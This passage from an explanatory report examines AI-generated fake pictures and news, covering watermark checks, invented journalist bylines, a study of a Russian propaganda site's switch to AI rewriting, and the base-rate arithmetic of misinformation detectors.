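The picture did mislead people. Summers describes an Australian man who presented it as genuine in a video about the riots, and Israelinfo's *Пожилая пара в нижнем белье* reports that right-wing politicians and bloggers in several countries referred to it. But some people who share a picture may not believe it, or may not care whether it is real. Many who saw this one may already have heard the unconfirmed story, so the picture's effect is hard to separate from the story's.

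In the last of these cases, an X user posted a picture on 30 November that showed a US airport security agent in a face-covering veil scanning a passenger. Lead Stories' *FAKE Photo Shows TSA Agent In Face-Covering Veil Scanning Passenger At Airport* (2026) again found a watermark with OpenAI's tool. The commercial detector Hive rated the picture 99.2% likely to be AI-generated. A sign in the background was also missing a word, and it welcomed people to the United States, although border officers, not security agents, process arrivals. The accompanying text was only "Irony in a pic," so a text detector would have had no claim to check.

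### Invented journalists

An investigation by the technology site Futurism exposed the main case involving articles, which the Global Investigative Journalism Network recounts in *The Rise of AI-Generated ‘News’ and Fake Journalists* (November 2026). A company run by three Australian brothers had bought dozens of legitimate news publications and published thousands of articles under more than 50 author names. Futurism found invented credentials, as well as contradictions that are common in unedited AI text.

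When Futurism asked for comment, the company deleted dozens of author profiles and later admitted that the names did not belong to real people. It then kept publishing AI-generated stories, some credited to an "editorial team". The case shows that generated articles can circulate in large numbers under the names of established publications. It is weaker evidence of false news, because an article with an invented author can still be accurate.

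An Iranian influence operation, named "Bogus Bylines" in OpenAI's report of 8 October 2026, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, used the same trick on other people's publications. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how it placed almost 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists. Under one of these names, Ervin B. Hoskins, it warned Americans about the war with Iran in a small Florida newspaper. According to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT to revise the articles and write the cover letters to editors, and pitched to small and medium-sized outlets around the world.

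OpenAI could connect the articles because it could see what the operators did on its own service. Outside readers don't have those records, but one piece of evidence was public. Сизов (2026) reports in *Іранські фейки, що створені ШІ, ативно публікуються в американських інтернет-виданнях* that OpenAI's online verification tool identified Hoskins's portrait as AI-made. Meta had also come across one of the other names in March, when it stopped an Iranian campaign.

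The articles got past human editors. It is unclear whether any of the outlets ran an automatic detector, so the case doesn't show that the operators evaded one.

### What a watermark can establish

The watermark in all three picture cases was SynthID, which Google DeepMind developed. The generator builds an invisible pattern into the pixels, and a matching tool can later recover it. Lead Stories reports that OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao were also using SynthID by October 2026. Wu and colleagues point out that a screenshot or a file conversion can remove a C2PA record of origin.

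A watermark is good evidence that AI was involved, but Google's tool reports only that a picture was "created or edited" with AI. A real photograph that someone retouched with AI could give the same result as a generated one.

Finding no watermark is much weaker evidence. Suppose a fact-checker thinks there is a 50% chance that a picture is AI-generated. If 60% of generated pictures come from companies that use the watermark, and it survives sharing in 90% of those, the tool will recognise 54% of generated pictures. If it never finds a watermark in a genuine photograph, the chance that a picture is generated after a negative result is

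0.5 × 0.46 / (0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 1) = 32%

A forger can lower the tool's success rate by choosing a model that adds no watermark. The forgers in the three cases used mainstream services whose marks anyone could check, which suggests that hiding the pictures' origin was not a priority. The EU and China now have binding transparency rules for AI content, but a forger who runs an open model on their own computer can ignore them.

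A mark of origin also doesn't show whether a story is true. Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) call this the "validity gap" in *Industrialized Deception*. Wu and colleagues give an example similar to the Port Ellery story. Chinese authorities detained someone for publishing a fabricated video of a bridge collapse in Chongqing, even though the post was labeled as AI-generated.

### What AI changed at one propaganda site

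The best measurements of AI's effect on a real influence operation come from text. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 on DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as a US news outlet.

Until September of that year, the site copied articles almost word for word from outlets such as RT and The Gateway Pundit. On 20 September it began publishing rewritten versions instead, mostly of stories from Fox News and Russian state media. Some of the rewrites still contained notes from the language model, including one that named OpenAI's GPT-3.

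After the change, the site published 2.4 times as many articles a day. Its output had dropped in the two months before, so the researchers used an earlier, busier period as the baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase. They caution that the operators may have changed other things at the same time, such as staff or budget, so AI may not account for the whole rise.

Wack and colleagues also found a wider range of subjects. They used a model that gives each article a probability p_i for each of 28 topics, and calculated the entropy

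H = −Σ p_i log p_i

This measure is zero when an article has only one topic and rises as the article mixes in more. The average across articles rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%. But this average reflects how mixed each article is, not how varied the site's coverage is. A site that published 28 articles, each on a different single topic, would have an average of zero. The longer list of sources is better evidence that the site had broadened its coverage.

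The researchers measured persuasion by showing 880 US adults articles about Russia's invasion of Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Reading either kind substantially increased agreement with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Readers found the site about equally credible in both periods. AI seems to have increased the site's output without an obvious loss of persuasiveness, although one experiment with 20 articles could miss a small loss.

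These results do not show that AI wrote the site's most successful lies. The rewritten articles mostly served to make the site look like a working newspaper. Among them, the operation placed more than a dozen invented stories, mainly about corruption in Ukraine. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress, repeated a false story that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts.

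The researchers could easily trace the earlier copies by searching for exact phrases, but the same method found no matches for the rewritten articles. They could still identify many of the originals because both versions had the same facts and quotations, appeared on the same day and used the same pictures. A system that compared pictures as well as wording might therefore have found connections that it would have missed by comparing wording alone.

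### Do forgers test their work against detectors?

No public case appears to show a forger submitting news items to a detector and revising them until they passed, as the programs in the laboratory attacks did. DC Weekly's operators did not even remove the notes that revealed their use of a language model. News coverage of OpenAI's October report describes operators who used ChatGPT to revise and translate articles, write to editors and report to superiors, but does not mention tests against detectors.

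The Russian operation in that report, "Dark Clark", relied little on generated news. *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators using its models to make campaign content. They mainly used the models to write internal reports. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that they also made fake leaked documents. But much of what their front organisation published was original research by employees in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for.

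Other OpenAI reports from 2026 show a similar mix. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments and pictures blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* describes a fake think tank whose website contained copied academic work. Investigators first noticed it because of AI-generated posts, but much of the deception used older methods.

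AI developers' threat reports can easily miss forgers testing their articles against detectors, because a developer sees only what people do with its own models. If a forger writes an article in ChatGPT and pastes it into another company's detector, OpenAI's records will contain only the first step. Forgers who run an open model on their own computers may leave no record with any developer.

Fact-checks have a different bias, because they include only fakes that someone exposed. Suppose 100 generated pictures circulate and the available tools recognise 70 of them. If fact-checkers debunk 90% of those and 20% of the others, they will publish 69 debunkings. The tools will have worked in 63 of these, or 91%, even though they recognise only 70% of all the pictures. The successful watermark checks in Paris and Australia are therefore weak evidence of how many generated pictures go unnoticed.

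Some of the hardest fakes to recognise may be almost entirely genuine photographs. The verification expert Henk van Ess describes photographs in which a forger has used AI to change one detail, such as a badge on a soldier's uniform. He warns in *When seeing is no longer believing* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) that a detector alone will probably fail on such material, as will traditional detective work alone.

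### Why false posts get through without evasion

A false post can stay online even if its author did nothing to fool a detector. The platform may not run a detector on that kind of post, or it may allow AI illustrations. It may also set the detector to flag very few posts, because true posts usually far outnumber false ones.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 posts are false. A detector catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 10% of the true ones:

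| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False posts** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| **True posts** | 9,900 | 89,100 | 99,000 |
| **Total** | 10,800 | 89,200 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 10,800 flags are right, a precision of 8.3%. If π is the share of posts that are false, r the detector's recall and f its false-alarm rate, then

precision = π · r / [π · r + (1 − π) · f]

A platform that deleted every flagged post would remove 11 true posts for each false one. Having people check the flags instead would take 900 hours at five minutes each. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.9%.

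A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but lets more false posts through. With false alarms capped at 5%, the multimodal models that Yang and colleagues tested on counterfeit documents caught only about a tenth of the fakes. At such a setting, most forgers would succeed on the first attempt and have no reason to rewrite anything.

Hive did much better in those tests, catching 75.2% of generated images and wrongly flagging 0.9% of real ones. If it kept those rates on a platform where 1% of images were generated, about 46% of the images it flagged would be generated.

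The same arithmetic makes successful evasion hard to notice. If forgers learned to rewrite their posts so that the detector caught 45% instead of 90%, it would flag 450 false posts rather than 900, and total flags would fall only from 10,800 to 10,350, about 4%. A platform could easily mistake that for normal variation unless it regularly checked a random sample of the posts its detector had passed.

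### How much does AI add to the supply?

Loth and colleagues expect AI to industrialise deception, and they think computing power is replacing human labour as the main limit on disinformation campaigns. They describe autonomous agents that could study an audience, produce text and pictures for it, and adjust their approach based on how people respond. But one of the main systems they cite as evidence was built to investigate influence operations, so it shows that such automation is feasible but doesn't show that propagandists already use it.

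Some campaigns have used AI to produce more content. Researchers at Reset Tech and Check First counted 587 pieces of content in eight months from the pro-Russian campaign Operation Overload, most of them made with the help of AI. They attributed the increase to free consumer tools, according to RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. An investigator quoted in Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) expects lower costs to let more companies offer influence campaigns for hire. OpenAI thinks such a company probably ran Bogus Bylines.

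Sceptics can point out that forgers already had an easy source of pictures in old footage. Lee and Summers, in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online*, found old, unrelated footage circulating alongside AI-generated material after the Paris riots. Reposting a real video with a false caption takes seconds, and the footage contains no traces of AI for a detector to find. Most of the fact-checks EDMO counted in July 2026 did not concern AI content.

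Publishing more doesn't guarantee more influence either. NBC News reported in *Large online propaganda campaigns are flooding the internet with 'AI slop'* (2025) that the social media analytics company Graphika had studied nine influence operations and found that all had increased their use of AI, though they often used it badly. OpenAI estimated that the Russian think tank had reached relatively small audiences. People can read only so many posts a day, so a campaign that doubles its output may mostly draw readers away from its own other posts. The DC Weekly study measured how much the site published and how persuasive its articles were, but not how many more people read them.

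Daepp (2025) and eight co-authors interviewed fact-checkers, journalists and officials in Taiwan and India, as well as influencers and political consultants in India. They concluded that deception was neither the main reason for using AI in propaganda nor the main way it had an effect. They also found that the idea of "deepfakes" had too much influence on which defences people prioritised. Interviews can show how people use AI, but not how much generated news circulates.

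How much AI contributes probably depends on the story. Old footage works well for a riot because burning cars look much alike. A generator helps more when no suitable picture exists, as with the alleged attack on the couple in Paris or the collapse of a particular bridge in Port Ellery.
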